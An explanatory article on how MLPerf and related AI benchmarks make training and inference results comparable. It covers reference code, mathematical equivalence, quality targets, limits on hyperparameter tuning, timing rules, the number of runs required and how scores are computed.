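# Run rules, reference code and peer review in AI benchmarking

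## Why the same benchmark can give incomparable results

In computing, a benchmark is a fixed task that people run on different products to compare the results. In artificial intelligence (AI), the word covers two kinds of test. A system benchmark measures how fast a particular combination of hardware and software carries out an AI task, such as training a model or answering queries with a trained one, and the result is a time or a rate. A model benchmark measures how well the model itself does on tasks such as exam questions or programming jobs, and the result is usually the percentage it gets right.

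Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, a post on the chip maker Nvidia's blog, gives an example of a system benchmark. On a test that trains the language model DeepSeek-V3, 256 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips took 16 minutes and 1,024 took about four. These times measure how fast the chips train the model, not how good the model is. The share of a set of maths problems that DeepSeek-V3 gets right would be a model-benchmark score, and the choice of chip shouldn't affect it.

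That speed test belongs to MLPerf, a family of system benchmarks run by MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and universities. Several of its members sell the hardware under test. MLPerf has the most developed rules in AI for making results comparable. Model benchmarks have far fewer, and developers often publish scores for their own models that nobody outside has checked. Both kinds of benchmark need such rules, because a time of sixteen minutes can only be judged fast or slow against other people's results on the same test.

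### Three meanings of "reproducible"

People use "reproducible" loosely for three properties, and a result can have one of them without the others. Suppose a company announces that its machine trains an image classifier in 60 minutes. The result is repeatable if the same team gets about 60 minutes again on the same set-up. It is reproducible, in the strict sense, if another team gets about 60 minutes by following the company's code and description. It is comparable with a rival's 50 minutes if the two times measure the same thing, so that a buyer can learn something about the machines from the ten-minute gap.

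Buyers mostly want comparable results, and reproducibility alone does not guarantee them. Hardware companies have long used ResNet-50, an image classifier, to demonstrate speed. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng et al., 2019), which set out the design of MLPerf's training tests, identifies at least five variants of ResNet-50. They differ in details such as which layer shrinks the image. Two companies could each publish a ResNet-50 training time that anyone can reproduce to the minute, but the times would not be comparable if the companies had trained different variants.

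### What makes training hard to time

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts. For each batch of examples, the system computes the gradient, which is how a small change in each weight would affect the error. It then moves every weight a step in the direction that should reduce the error and goes on to the next batch. One pass through the whole data set is an epoch. The learning rate sets the size of the steps. The learning rate and the batch size are hyperparameters, settings that somebody chooses before training starts. From time to time the system tests the model on validation examples, which it keeps out of training, and the accuracy on these is the usual measure of the model's quality.

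Throughput, the number of images or words a system processes per second, can be a misleading measure of speed because engineers can raise it in ways that damage the model. A common trick is to store numbers with fewer bits, because chips do lower-precision arithmetic faster. Mattson and colleagues point out that the loss of accuracy may appear only after tens of epochs, and that with some number formats the model never matches the quality that full precision gives. Short speed tests and microbenchmarks, which time single operations, would show the higher speed but not the lost accuracy. Detecting that loss requires a complete training session. *AIBench Training* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2021), which describes a rival suite of tests, notes that this can take several weeks on a small system.

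MLPerf Training times the whole job. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* defines the measure as how fast a system trains a model to a target quality. For ResNet-50 in the earliest round, v0.5, the target was 74.9% of validation images classified correctly. If a shortcut keeps the model below the target, the run gets no time.

The amount of computation needed to reach a quality target depends on the size of the machine. Large machines work best with large batches, because many chips can split a batch but training steps have to run one after another. Large batches train the model less efficiently. Mattson and colleagues report that in round v0.5, ResNet-50 took about 64 epochs to reach the target with batches of about 4,000 images, and could take more than 80 with batches of about 16,000, which adds 30% to the computation.

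The training set has 1.28 million images, so 64 epochs at the smaller batch size take roughly 20,000 steps, and 83 epochs at the larger one take roughly 6,500. The larger machine uses the larger batch size to cut the number of steps by about two thirds, but it also has to process about 106 million images, compared with 82 million on the smaller machine. If its throughput is four times as high, it finishes training only about 3.1 times as fast.

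Comparing throughput favours large systems, while requiring everyone to use the same batch size would put them at a severe disadvantage. MLPerf lets submitters, the organisations that run the benchmark and hand in results, choose the batch size and adjust the learning rate to suit. But small changes to hyperparameters can affect the training time considerably, and a company with computing power to spare can try more of them. MLPerf limits tuning to try to keep companies from winning through larger hyperparameter searches.

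Training time varies from run to run even when the code, hyperparameters and machine are fixed. Training begins from random weights and goes through the data in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. Mattson and colleagues trained two models from round v0.5 several times, changing only the seed. One was NCF, a recommender, and the other was MiniGo, which learns to play Go on a small board. The number of epochs needed to reach the target differed between runs of the same model. MiniGo varied considerably even when the seed stayed the same.

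Hardware and software both help explain that last finding. Computers round the result of each addition, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms. In a large machine where chips contribute their gradients as they finish, that order can change from one run to the next. Some software also times several algorithms during the run and uses the fastest, so the choice of algorithm can change too. These small differences then affect every later step. Tang and colleagues count this among the basic difficulties of the field, because a benchmark has to be repeatable but deep learning allows many different, equally valid outcomes.

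The practical danger is selective reporting. A company that trained a model twenty times and reported its best time could appear faster than an equally fast rival that trained it once. MLPerf requires several runs and averages most of them, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

Submissions also differ in their software, which is easy to overlook because the programs appear to do the same thing. Submitters use different frameworks, the software libraries for writing and training models. Most training uses momentum, a running total of past gradients that smooths out the steps. Mattson and colleagues found two versions of the momentum formula in common use. In both, w is a weight, g its gradient, m the momentum, η the learning rate and α the share of old momentum that carries over.

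- Caffe, an older framework: m ← αm + ηg, then w ← w − m
- PyTorch and TensorFlow: m ← αm + g, then w ← w − ηm

The Caffe and PyTorch versions take identical steps while η stays constant, but different steps after it changes. Nearly everyone lowers η during training, so two submitters could use the same hyperparameters and still train differently. Suppose α is 0.9, the gradient stays at 1, and η has been 0.1 for long enough that both versions take steps of size 1. If η is then cut to 0.01, the next step in the Caffe version is 0.9 × 1 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.91, because the accumulated momentum still includes the old learning rate. The PyTorch version applies the new rate to the whole accumulated total, so its next step is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. In many cases the effect on training is tiny, but with large batches it can keep a model from converging well.

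### From SPEC to MLPerf

Benchmarking was easier for older kinds of computing, because a conventional program tends to have one correct answer. Rival companies still needed a common body to write the tests. After the advances in microprocessors and databases of the 1980s, industry consortia formed the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) for Unix servers and the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) for databases. Mattson and colleagues say the success of both inspired MLPerf.

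Among the early deep learning benchmarks, DeepBench, from the Chinese company Baidu, timed single operations, while Fathom and TBD ran whole models but measured throughput without regard to accuracy. DAWNBench, which appeared in 2017, was the first competition with many entrants to measure the time to reach a set accuracy, and it collected the entrants' source code so that others could reproduce the results. It also let entrants change almost anything, including the model, the training method, the software and the hardware. One entrant might use progressive resizing, which means training on small images first and larger ones later, while another trained the ordinary way on a different chip. Both times were valid, but nobody could tell how much of the gap came from the chip and how much from progressive resizing. The results were therefore much more useful to people developing training methods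 than to people buying hardware.

MLCommons traces its founding to the MLPerf benchmarks, which began in 2018. The design paper has authors from Google, Intel, Nvidia and Facebook as well as Stanford and Harvard, so direct competitors wrote the rules together. Like DAWNBench, MLPerf measures the time taken to train a model to a set quality, but it has two divisions. In the closed division, a submission must be mathematically equivalent to the organisers' reference implementation, so that differences in time come from the system. In the open division, submitters may change the model and the method, as DAWNBench's entrants did, but must keep the same data and measure of quality.

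Closed results are directly comparable only within a round, meaning one cycle of submission, review and publication. The best results for 16-chip systems improved by a factor of 1.3 on average between rounds v0.5 and v0.6 of MLPerf Training, which were six months apart and used the same hardware. They improved even though the organisers had raised several quality targets (ResNet-50's went from 74.9% to 75.9%). Mattson and colleagues credit the gain partly to better software and partly to rule changes, so it would be wrong to attribute the difference between a v0.5 time and a v0.6 time to the chips.

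Tang and colleagues raise a different objection, that a handful of tests can mislead a buyer. Their suite, AIBench, has nineteen tasks, while the MLPerf Training round of the time had eight models. In their own measurements, Google's TPU chips were extremely fast at image classification but officially supported few models, a limitation that ordinary graphics chips (GPUs) did not have. They were promoting a competitor to MLPerf, but their point holds, because a fair comparison on one task is evidence only about that task. MLPerf's designers accept something close to this. They refuse to combine the tests into one overall score because, they argue, no weighting would suit every user.

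### MLPerf at the end of 2026

MLCommons now has more than 125 member organisations and has gathered over 90,000 results. The current list of suites from MLCommons goes well beyond training. It covers inference, which means running a finished model, on data-centre servers, small local machines, phones and very small devices, and it has separate tests for cars, personal computers, storage and scientific supercomputing. Training and Inference have each had two rounds this year:

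| Suite and version | Results published in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inference v6.0 | 1 April |
| Training v6.0 | 16 June |
| Inference v6.1 | 16 September |
| Endpoints v1.0 | 9 November |
| Training v6.1 | 16 November |

The June date comes from MLCommons (2026). Inference v6.1 drew submissions from a record 30 organisations, according to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), and added a test of a complete system that searches a document collection and writes an answer from what it finds.

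In Endpoints, the newest suite, the benchmark program sends queries over a network to a service the submitter chooses, which may be a rented cloud service. Submitters can also hand in results at any time, because MLCommons judged a twice-yearly schedule too slow for a market where major models appear every few weeks. As a result, some figures are published before peer review is complete. Nvidia's blog post in November set two Endpoints results side by side. According to a footnote, MLCommons had verified the figures for the older GB300 system, but those for Vera Rubin were provisional and could still change in peer review.

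Even results from the same round may not be usefully comparable, because submitters choose what to enter. When the Inference v6.0 results came out in April, The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) called them only partly comparable, since Nvidia, AMD and Intel had used different system configurations, models and scenarios, and each presented the numbers that suited it. For the September round, HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reported that AMD came first on the DeepSeek-R1 test with a cluster of 512 GPUs, while Nvidia had measured its GB300 and GB200 hardware in configurations of 288. To compare the chips themselves, a reader has to divide each result by the number of GPUs, and even that gives only a rough estimate, because large systems rarely keep the full speed of every chip.

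Readers can trace how each MLPerf result was produced. A working group writes the reference code that defines the task. Submitters run their own versions of it and submit the logs, the code and a description of the system. Competing submitters review one another's entries and can object, and an auditor may have a submitter reproduce its result on the original machine. MLCommons then publishes the results that pass these checks.

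## Writing reference code and deciding what submitters may change

For each MLPerf Training benchmark, a task force from the member organisations writes a reference implementation, which defines the test. It is a working program that prepares the data, builds the model and trains it to the quality target. Submitters may rewrite it for their own chips and in any framework, but in the closed division the rewritten program must do the same mathematics.

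A written description would leave too much open, because the name ResNet-50 covers at least five models. MLPerf chose v1.5, which Mattson and colleagues specify with three details. ResNet-50 consists of blocks, each with a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output. In v1.5, this addition comes after batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing through the network. The shortcut around the first block has no 1×1 convolution, and the layers that shrink the image are 3×3 convolutions, which combine each point with its neighbours.

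The amount of computation depends on which layer shrinks the image. A 1×1 convolution that halves the width and height reads only one point in four, and the 3×3 layer after it has a smaller image to process. A company that timed this variant would be timing less computation.

The reference also fixes the other things that affect learning, including how the program draws the starting weights, the order in which it goes through the data, any cropping or rotation of images, and the optimiser, which is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. It also fixes which validation examples count towards measured quality and how often training pauses to run them.

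### Plain code rather than fast code

MLCommons' *Contributing*, its guide to writing these references, asks for minimal, readable code. Arithmetic must use 32-bit numbers or bfloat16, a 16-bit format, so that the reference shows how the model learns without aggressive rounding. The code runs in a container that includes exact versions of all its libraries. When the organisers freeze the code, it must run without error on one of four listed machines, three from Nvidia and one with AMD chips. Each setting that submitters may tune has its own command-line option, which accepts only permitted types of value to prevent accidental rule violations.

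The references are not meant to be fast, and Mattson and colleagues warn against using them to assess or compare performance. MLCommons acknowledges in the notes to its code that the references "could be improved in many ways".

Tuned code can run much faster than plain code. *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) describes how AMD's engineers raised throughput on FLUX.1, an image generator, by 28% by replacing the default code for one operation, a rescaling step called RMSNorm. So timing a reference on two chips would mainly show which chip the plain code happened to suit, and a vendor that advertised a speed-up "over the reference" would be comparing its speed with that of code nobody had tried to make fast.

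### What "mathematically equivalent" has to mean

It isn't enough for a submitter to use an optimiser with the right name, because Caffe and PyTorch use different momentum formulas and both versions are called stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Suppose the momentum coefficient is 0.9, the gradient is 1 at both of the first two steps, and the learning rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01 between them.

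| | Caffe's form | PyTorch's form |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum after step 1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 1 |
| Weight moves by | 0.1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| Momentum after step 2 | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.9 × 1 + 1 = 1.9 |
| Weight moves by | 0.1 | 0.01 × 1.9 = 0.019 |
| Total movement | 0.200 | 0.119 |

A submitter with a PyTorch-style optimiser can still match a Caffe-style reference by multiplying the stored momentum by the old learning rate divided by the new one whenever the rate changes. Here that ratio is 10, so the second step gives 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10, and the update is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, as in Caffe. The code still differs from the reference, but it computes the same update at every step, including those where the learning rate changes.

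To count as equivalent, a submission has to use the same formulas as the reference code, which would give the same answers if computers did not round. The digits themselves can't be required to match, because libraries split large calculations into blocks that suit a chip's memory, and different block sizes produce different rounding errors. Mattson and colleagues counted roughly ten algorithms for one half of a convolution in a single version of Nvidia's cuDNN library, all algebraically the same. A rule that required matching digits would in effect require the same chip and the same library, leaving nothing to compare.

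Porting reference code between frameworks takes care. PyTorch and TensorFlow handle asymmetric padding (extra rows on one side of an image) differently, so weights from one may not work properly in the other. Their data pipelines may also crop, zoom and rotate images in different orders.

One change in AMD's v6.0 entries alters the rounding but not the formula. AMD trained two language models largely with 4-bit numbers, which can represent very few values, so one unusually large number in a group makes the rest inaccurate. Before rounding, the software multiplies each block of values by a fixed matrix that spreads the outlier across the block. The matrix is orthogonal, so its effect cancels exactly over the forward and backward passes. Arunachalam and colleagues found that randomised versions of this step did not keep training stable.

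The 4-bit rounding itself is a much bigger departure from the reference. MLPerf lets submitters choose the number format and relies on the quality target to catch any damage. On the Llama 2 70B test, which adapts a finished language model by training a small set of extra weights, AMD's 4-bit training alone never reached the target. The team therefore trained in 4-bit for most of the run, then fetched an 8-bit copy of the weights from the host computer's memory and finished in 8-bit. The slower 8-bit stretch counts towards AMD's time, which seems right because the result then reflects both the speed gained from 4-bit training and the time spent repairing the damage.

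### Closed or open

The drawback of the closed division is that everyone must use the model and training method the organisers picked. A company that designs a chip and a model to suit each other may offer customers a real gain, but it can show that gain only in the open division, where training times are a poor measure of the hardware alone.

The closed division is more useful for choosing between machines. But its rules still favour some machines over others, because the organisers decide which methods count as standard. In round v0.6 they allowed LARS in the ResNet-50 test. LARS is an optimiser that sets a separate learning rate for each layer, so it copes better with very large batches. Allowing it was one of the rule changes that helped shorten times between v0.5 and v0.6. In the tests common to both rounds, the fastest results used 5.5 times as many chips on average in v0.6. A company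 that could assemble thousands of chips had more to gain from LARS than one that sold single machines.

MLPerf Inference, which times trained models, must also limit what submitters may change. Its DeepSeek-R1 test allows speculative decoding, in which a small extra part of the model guesses the next few words and the full model checks them. The more guesses the full model accepts, the faster the answer comes. For Inference v6.0, MLCommons (2026) forbids submitters from training this part further, fine-tuning it or storing it in fewer bits. Otherwise, a submitter could train it on text like the test questions and report a speed that customers would not get on other text.

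### Setting the quality target

Organisers want a target close to the best accuracy anyone has achieved with the model. They also want every run to reach it after about the same amount of training. These aims conflict because accuracy rises steeply at first and then slowly for a long time.

Suppose chance moves a run's accuracy up or down by 0.1 percentage points. That changes when the run reaches the target by a tenth of an epoch if the model is still gaining a point per epoch, but by five epochs if it is gaining 0.02 points per epoch. A target on the flat part of the accuracy curve therefore turns trivial differences in accuracy into large differences in training time.

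An early target has its own problems. When Mattson and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with five different seeds, the accuracies were much noisier in the first 30 epochs than later. An early target would also let through shortcuts whose damage shows only late in training. The guide for reference writers tells them to pick a point just past the bend in the curve, then try between about 10 and 100 seeds, all of which must reach the target.

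Under the guide, a reference should take about seven days on one GPU, though a few large models take far longer. Writers may lower the target to stay close to that time. Some v0.5 targets were also set slightly below the published results so that every framework could reach them reliably.

How often a run checks its quality also affects its time. The guide gives the example of an earlier benchmark based on GPT-3, where training took about 580,000 samples over about 284 steps and each check took about as long as one step. With 14 checks, testing would add 5% to the run time, but the checks would be about 41,000 samples apart, so a run that just missed the target would have to train 7% longer before its next check. The working group chose 24 checks, which added about 8% to the run time and cut the extra training after a near miss to 4%.

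### Keeping the list of settings short

Submitters choose the batch size to suit their machines. For each test, the organisers decide which other settings submitters may change, and the number of these settings has varied.

| Test | Settings open to submitters besides batch size |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (v0.5) | Learning-rate schedule |
| GNMT, translation (v0.5) | Learning rate; shape, start and interval of its decay; shape and length of the warm-up |
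| NCF, recommendation (v0.5) | One of two optimisers, learning rate, two coefficients of the optimiser |
| Llama 3.1 8B (v5.1) | Learning rate, length of the warm-up |
| GPT-OSS 20B (v6.0) | Learning rate, length of the warm-up |

Warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises to its full value. AMD describes the Llama list in its account of the v5.1 round, and MLCommons (2026) gives the list for GPT-OSS 20B.

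The lists are short because each extra setting greatly increases the compute needed for a search, which big companies can best afford. If a submitter tries five values of each setting, three settings give 125 combinations and six give 15,625. A run of GPT-OSS 20B takes about 6.5 hours, so a single machine would need 34 days for the 125 combinations and more than eleven years for the 15,625. Real searches are more efficient, but they still need more compute as the list grows. According to AnandTech's *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs*, an MLPerf speaker said at the 2019 Hot Chips conference that finding good hyperparameters was expensive and beside the point, and would turn the benchmark into "a search contest".

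On its largest v6.0 test, which trains DeepSeek-V3, MLCommons (2026) leaves even less room. The batch must contain at least 15,360 text sequences, and a formula gives the learning rate η for a batch of size B:

η = 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ × √(B / 16,384)

At the minimum batch size, this is about 2.32 × 10⁻⁵. Under this rule, quadrupling the batch size doubles the learning rate, whereas the common practice for ResNet-50 is to quadruple the learning rate too.

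The minimum batch size is more debatable than the formula. MLCommons found that the model also trained efficiently with batches of 512 to about 2,000. It set the minimum higher because DeepSeek's own training had peaked at 15,360, and because it wanted to prevent "hero runs" with tiny batches that don't reflect real training. This puts small systems at a disadvantage, since they could have used the smaller batches well. They can still run another benchmark in the suite, GPT-OSS 20B, on a single machine with eight GPUs.

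### Borrowing a rival's settings

Even with a short list, a submitter may miss a good combination of hyperparameters. During the review after submission, MLPerf Training lets submitters adopt a competitor's hyperparameters for a benchmark, rerun the test and replace their result. They may not change their hardware or software at the same time.

In the first two rounds, several submissions got faster this way. Submitters usually borrowed settings from systems similar in size to their own, as one would expect when batch size and learning rate depend on each other. The settings also worked across different chips (CPUs, GPUs and Google's TPUs), number formats and software libraries. Mattson and colleagues conclude that hyperparameters are fairly portable between systems of the same scale.

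This is good news for the closed division, because if each chip had needed its own settings, nobody could have told whether a slow time came from a slow chip or a poor search. The evidence is thin, though, because it consists of cases where borrowing settings worked, with no count of those where it failed. A company with by far the largest machine in a round may also find no one of similar size to borrow from. Borrowing also weakens the incentive to search hard, because a rival can copy the winning settings a few weeks later. For a benchmark of machines, that is arguably a benefit, since the less a time depends on the search, the more it reflects the system.

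### AlgoPerf, where tuning is part of the test

AlgoPerf, another MLCommons benchmark, reverses the arrangement. Entrants all train the same models on the same hardware and compete on their training algorithms. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), the paper behind it, gives better update rules, tuning protocols, learning-rate schedules and data selection methods as examples of what might win.

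MLCommons' *AlgoPerf* results page lists eight fixed workloads, each with its own data, model and target. One predicts clicks on advertisements and must reach its target within 7,703 seconds. Entrants must train all eight without settings specific to any one of them, so an algorithm gets no credit for gains that come from tuning it specifically for images, for example.

Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, who analysed the first competition, describe two rulesets. Under external tuning, the entrant supplies one hyperparameter search space for all workloads. The algorithm gets five trials, and the fastest counts. Under self-tuning, the algorithm must have no user-set hyperparameters and makes all its adjustments during the timed run.

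An MLPerf training time excludes the search for good settings, so a company that spends weeks tuning before a ten-minute run has a published time of ten minutes. This suits a comparison of machines, where the method is given and counting tuning time would only obscure differences in hardware. It would be a poor way to compare algorithms, because the people who use an algorithm also have to tune it.

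### From proposal to frozen code

Before a round, the working group decides how many benchmarks it can handle and which kinds of AI task to add or drop. It may add at most two benchmarks per round and aims for one or none. A task force then drafts each proposal, and an advisory board, meant to bring in people who do not submit results, approves it or sends it back. The working group has the final vote. The submission rules of MLPerf, in a version from 2024, set out this schedule:

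| Weeks before submission | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 | Decide how many benchmarks the round can carry |
| 26 | Choose the kinds of task |
| 24 | Appoint a person in charge; task forces work on proposals |
| 20 | Advisory board signs off; the model is final |
| 16 | Code complete; only bug fixes from here |
| 12 | Reference convergence points due (records of how much training the reference needs) |
| 4 | No more bug fixes; the code is final |
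| 0 | Submission |

The inference group has shorter deadlines, freezing its models 14 weeks before submission and its code nine weeks before. Since rounds come about six months apart and preparation takes nearly seven months, work on one round has to begin before the previous one ends.

Benchmarks need new reference code as models go out of date. NVIDIA (2026) lists the seven tests in November's Training v6.1, and none of the seven tests from v0.5 remain. The newest test trains Qwen3.5 397B, a language model, by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and learns from their scores.

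MLCommons gives task forces an ordered checklist of decisions. They choose the data, the model, the framework, the machine and the number format, then plot how the error falls during training. After that, they decide which stretch of training to time and whether to start from random weights or from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. Near the end, they choose which settings submitters may change.

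Starting from a checkpoint skips the unstable early phase of training, but it can favour submitters who use the same framework as the reference, since everyone else has to convert the checkpoint. The guide for reference writers therefore requires conversion scripts for other popular frameworks. AMD welcomed the random start of the Llama 3.1 8B test because it left no checkpoint to convert. The choice of framework matters commercially because competitors write the references. The GPT-OSS 20B code uses AMD's training library, Primus, and the DeepSeek-V3 code uses Nvidia's. For GPT-OSS 20B, at least, the task force included both companies and checked the code on both companies' chips.

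### Faults in the reference code

GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a piece of text) to only a few of its many sub-networks. In the task force's early tests, the amount of training needed to reach the target varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 15% of the mean. MLCommons traced this variation to three causes.

- The code reshuffled the validation set before every quality check, so each check measured the model on different text. The reference now always uses the first 1,024 examples, in the same order.
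- The optimiser, Adam, divides each step by the recent size of the gradient plus a small constant, ε, which prevents division by nearly zero. The task force had set ε to 10⁻⁸, a common choice, and some runs went astray. It raised ε to 10⁻⁵.
- The spread of the random starting weights was not standard. The reference now sets it to 0.008.

Raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ stops Adam from taking nearly full-sized steps in response to very small gradients, which may be noise. Take a weight whose gradient is steady at 10⁻⁷. With the old value, Adam divides 10⁻⁷ by 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ and takes about 91% of a full step. With the new one, it divides by 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ and takes about 1%. A submitter whose code still used 10⁻⁸ would therefore be training differently from everybody else, even with the same model, data and learning rate.

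The three fixes together brought the variation below 5%. MLCommons gives no separate figures for each, so it is unclear which mattered most.

The DeepSeek-V3 reference had a different fault. Training starts from DeepSeek's published weights, but the benchmark splits text into tokens with Llama 3's vocabulary instead of DeepSeek's. The weights had been trained to distribute DeepSeek's tokens among the experts, so with the unfamiliar tokens some experts received far more work than others. This imbalance lasted for about half of the timed run, so the benchmark was partly measuring how well machines handled a problem that soon disappears in a real training run. The task force trained the weights for 50 more steps with the new vocabulary and made the result the official starting point. The load is now balanced for more than 98% of the run.

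The task forces caught these faults in time, but others get through. The data set for NCF, the recommendation test in the first rounds, was small enough to fit entirely in memory, so the test put none of the strain on the memory system that a real shop's or film service's data would. The organisers planned to replace it with a larger synthetic set in v0.7. Submitters could not fix the flaw themselves in the meantime, because both divisions require them to use the same data as the reference code.

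## Timing and repeating training runs

Once the organisers have frozen the reference code, submitters time their own versions of it. In the original design, which Mattson and colleagues describe, the clock starts when any part of the system first touches the training or validation data and stops when the model reaches the quality target. The time includes pauses to check quality, but excludes system start-up, a one-time conversion of the data into a faster format, and the first 20 minutes spent building the model.

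### What the clock leaves out

Start-up time depends mostly on how an administrator runs the cluster. Some administrators have every machine run diagnostics before a job begins, and a busy queue adds more delay, so including start-up in the measured time would give a buyer little information about training speed. Under MLPerf's rule, loading the data starts the clock, so a submitter gains nothing by loading the data set into memory during start-up.

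MLCommons (2021) drafted timing rules for a suite of scientific tests in which moving the data is a large part of the job. The data must begin on a shared file system, and copying it to each machine's own disk or memory counts towards the time. Submitters must also clear each machine's caches before a run, so that no data from the previous run remains in memory.

MLPerf excludes a limited amount of model-building time from the result because some frameworks first compile the model, translating it into a program optimised for the chip. Compiling takes a trivial share of an industrial training job that lasts weeks, but MLPerf's tests are much shorter, and on the largest machines compiling would make up most of the measured time. The exclusion is limited because a submitter could otherwise use a day of computing to produce the fastest possible program for one model, which few customers would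 do.

The twenty-minute allowance is long compared with today's fastest results. In the v6.0 round in June, the cloud company CoreWeave trained DeepSeek-V3 to its target in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GPUs, according to 快科技's *MLPerf 6.0训练榜单公布* (2026), a Chinese news report. Submitters could also use the allowance to run practice steps on made-up data, so that software that tries several algorithms has settled on the fastest before the clock starts. This seems fair for someone planning a month of training, but someone who trains many small models would have to wait for the compiler each time, and the published result leaves that wait out.

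Reformatting doesn't count toward the measured time because a company does it once and then trains on the converted data many times. MLPerf bans moving any processing that belongs to training into this stage, since submitters could otherwise do that work untimed. For example, image models usually train on a different random crop of each picture in every epoch, and cropping takes processor time. Without the ban, a submitter could make all the crops beforehand and save them to disk.

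Quality checks normally count toward the measured training time, and MLCommons advises reference writers to keep them to about 5% of the total. For some models they take 30% to 40%. The first remedy is to check on a tenth or a twentieth of the validation data, provided the accuracy curve looks the same as with all of it. That didn't work for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, because its checks involve running the whole generator. The working group excluded those checks from the measured time instead. The system saves copies of the model as it trains, and the submitter tests the copies afterwards.

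### How many runs are enough

Random seeds and rounding make training times vary even on one machine, so MLPerf requires several runs. In early reference runs with five seeds, the slowest run of the image classifier took 1.4% longer than the fastest. For the speech recogniser, the difference was 55%. MLPerf's designers studied the reference code and settled on five runs for vision tasks, so that 90% of entries from the same system would fall within 5%. Other tasks needed ten runs, with the aim of keeping 90% within 10%.

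Each extra run helps less than the one before, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of 10% of the mean, averages of ten runs have a standard deviation of about 3.2%, and 90% of them fall within about 5.2% of the true value. Halving that error would take forty runs.

Dell's *MLPerf Training introduction* lists a minimum of forty runs for the medical image segmentation test in round v3.0. In this test, a model outlines organs or tumours in scans. The data set is very small and training times vary a lot. In the same round, the large language model test, GPT-3, required only three runs, and the recommendation test required ten, up from the five that Dell lists for v2.0.

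The most recent full list in the MLCommons guide is for v5.1, the last round before the two held this year. The table below gives the required runs next to the results of the reference runs. The spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The last column compares the training needed at the largest recorded batch size with that at the smallest.

| Test in v5.1 | Runs required | Spread between reference runs | Extra training at the largest batch |
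|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, language | 3 | 3–4% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, language | 10 | 3–7% | 114% |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuning | 10 | 8–10% | 254% |
| FLUX.1, image generation | 10 | 3–6% | 114% |
| R-GAT, graphs | 10 | 4–5% | 212% |
| DLRM-dcnv2, recommendation | 10 | 3–8% | 35% |
| RetinaNet, object detection | 5 | 0–9% | 278% |

At least one of these tests still used ten runs in v6.0, since AMD's instructions for reproducing its Llama 2 70B result launch ten.

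The guide suggests fewer runs where the spread is small, but the run counts in the table do not follow that closely. FLUX.1 varies about as little as Llama 3.1 405B but needs ten runs instead of three. Most of the difference comes from how much compute each run takes. In v6.0, Microsoft's Azure trained Llama 3.1 405B in 7.07 minutes on 8,192 GPUs, or about 965 GPU-hours per run. Three runs use about 2,900 GPU-hours and ten would use about 9,650, not counting trial runs.

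In conference slides on the first rounds, Mattson (2020) reported that the spread grows at large batch sizes. In newer figures, the spread rises with batch size from 3% to 7% for Llama 3.1 8B, but falls from 9% to 3% for BERT, an older language model.

### From several times to one score

MLPerf drops the fastest and slowest times and averages the rest. If five runs take 20.1, 20.4, 20.9, 21.2 and 24.0 minutes, the score is (20.4 + 20.9 + 21.2) / 3 = 20.83 minutes. The plain average of all five is 21.32 minutes, about half a minute longer, mainly because it includes the 24.0-minute run.

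So a run slowed by a single failure, such as a bad network cable, doesn't count toward the score, and neither does a single lucky run. If the slowest run had taken 40 minutes, the score would still be 20.83, while the plain average would be 24.52. Two bad runs do affect the score. Changing the 21.2 in the original times to 25.0 would raise it to 21.77. With only three runs, the score is the middle time.

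MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* results page puts the remaining noise at very roughly ±2.5% for imaging tests and ±5% for the others. Two equally fast systems could therefore get language-model times 4% apart and be ranked differently.

Dropping the fastest and slowest runs does not stop a submitter from running the test many more times than necessary and choosing which runs to submit. For example, if a machine's runs average 20 minutes with a standard deviation of one minute and its owner does fifty runs, submitting the five fastest would give a score of about 18.4 minutes, 8% better than the machine's average. Splitting the fifty runs into ten sets of five, in the order they ran, and submitting the best set would give about 19.3 minutes.

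In a 2021 talk on the rules, David Kanter of MLCommons said submitters must run the benchmark the required number of times and submit the logs from all runs. Read plainly, that forbids submitting only the five fastest of fifty runs. The requirement is less clear for a company that has been running the same test for weeks while tuning, since at some point it has to stop practicing and begin the official set. Reviewers also see only the logs they receive, so they can't tell from five valid logs whether the submitter discarded other runs.

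The draft science rules explicitly allow some selection. In an optional test, a submitter trains many copies of a model at once, and the time runs from the first start to the last finish, so a single slow copy can lengthen the measured time. The submitter may remove slow copies as long as enough remain, but must submit a separate log for each copy trained. Removal has a drawback, because the score includes the number of copies that count, and a removed copy has still used part of the machine.

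### Checking how much training each run needed

A submitter can shorten a run by processing data faster, which MLPerf is meant to measure, or by reaching the target after less training. To control the second, MLCommons keeps reference convergence points (RCPs), which record how much training the reference code needs at a given batch size. A submission is supposed to do the same mathematics as the reference. The reference uses fairly precise arithmetic, so a submission with less precise arithmetic should need at least as much training. Needing noticeably less suggests that something else has changed, perhaps the optimiser or a setting that submitters may not touch.

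The task force makes the points by running the reference code at three or more batch sizes. At each size, it does at least twice as many runs as submitters must do, each with a different seed. It also checks quality more often than the benchmark will, to have more data when choosing the target. A test that requires ten runs therefore needs at least 60 reference runs. GPT-OSS 20B takes 6.5 hours to train on one machine, and 60 runs of that length would take more than 16 days.

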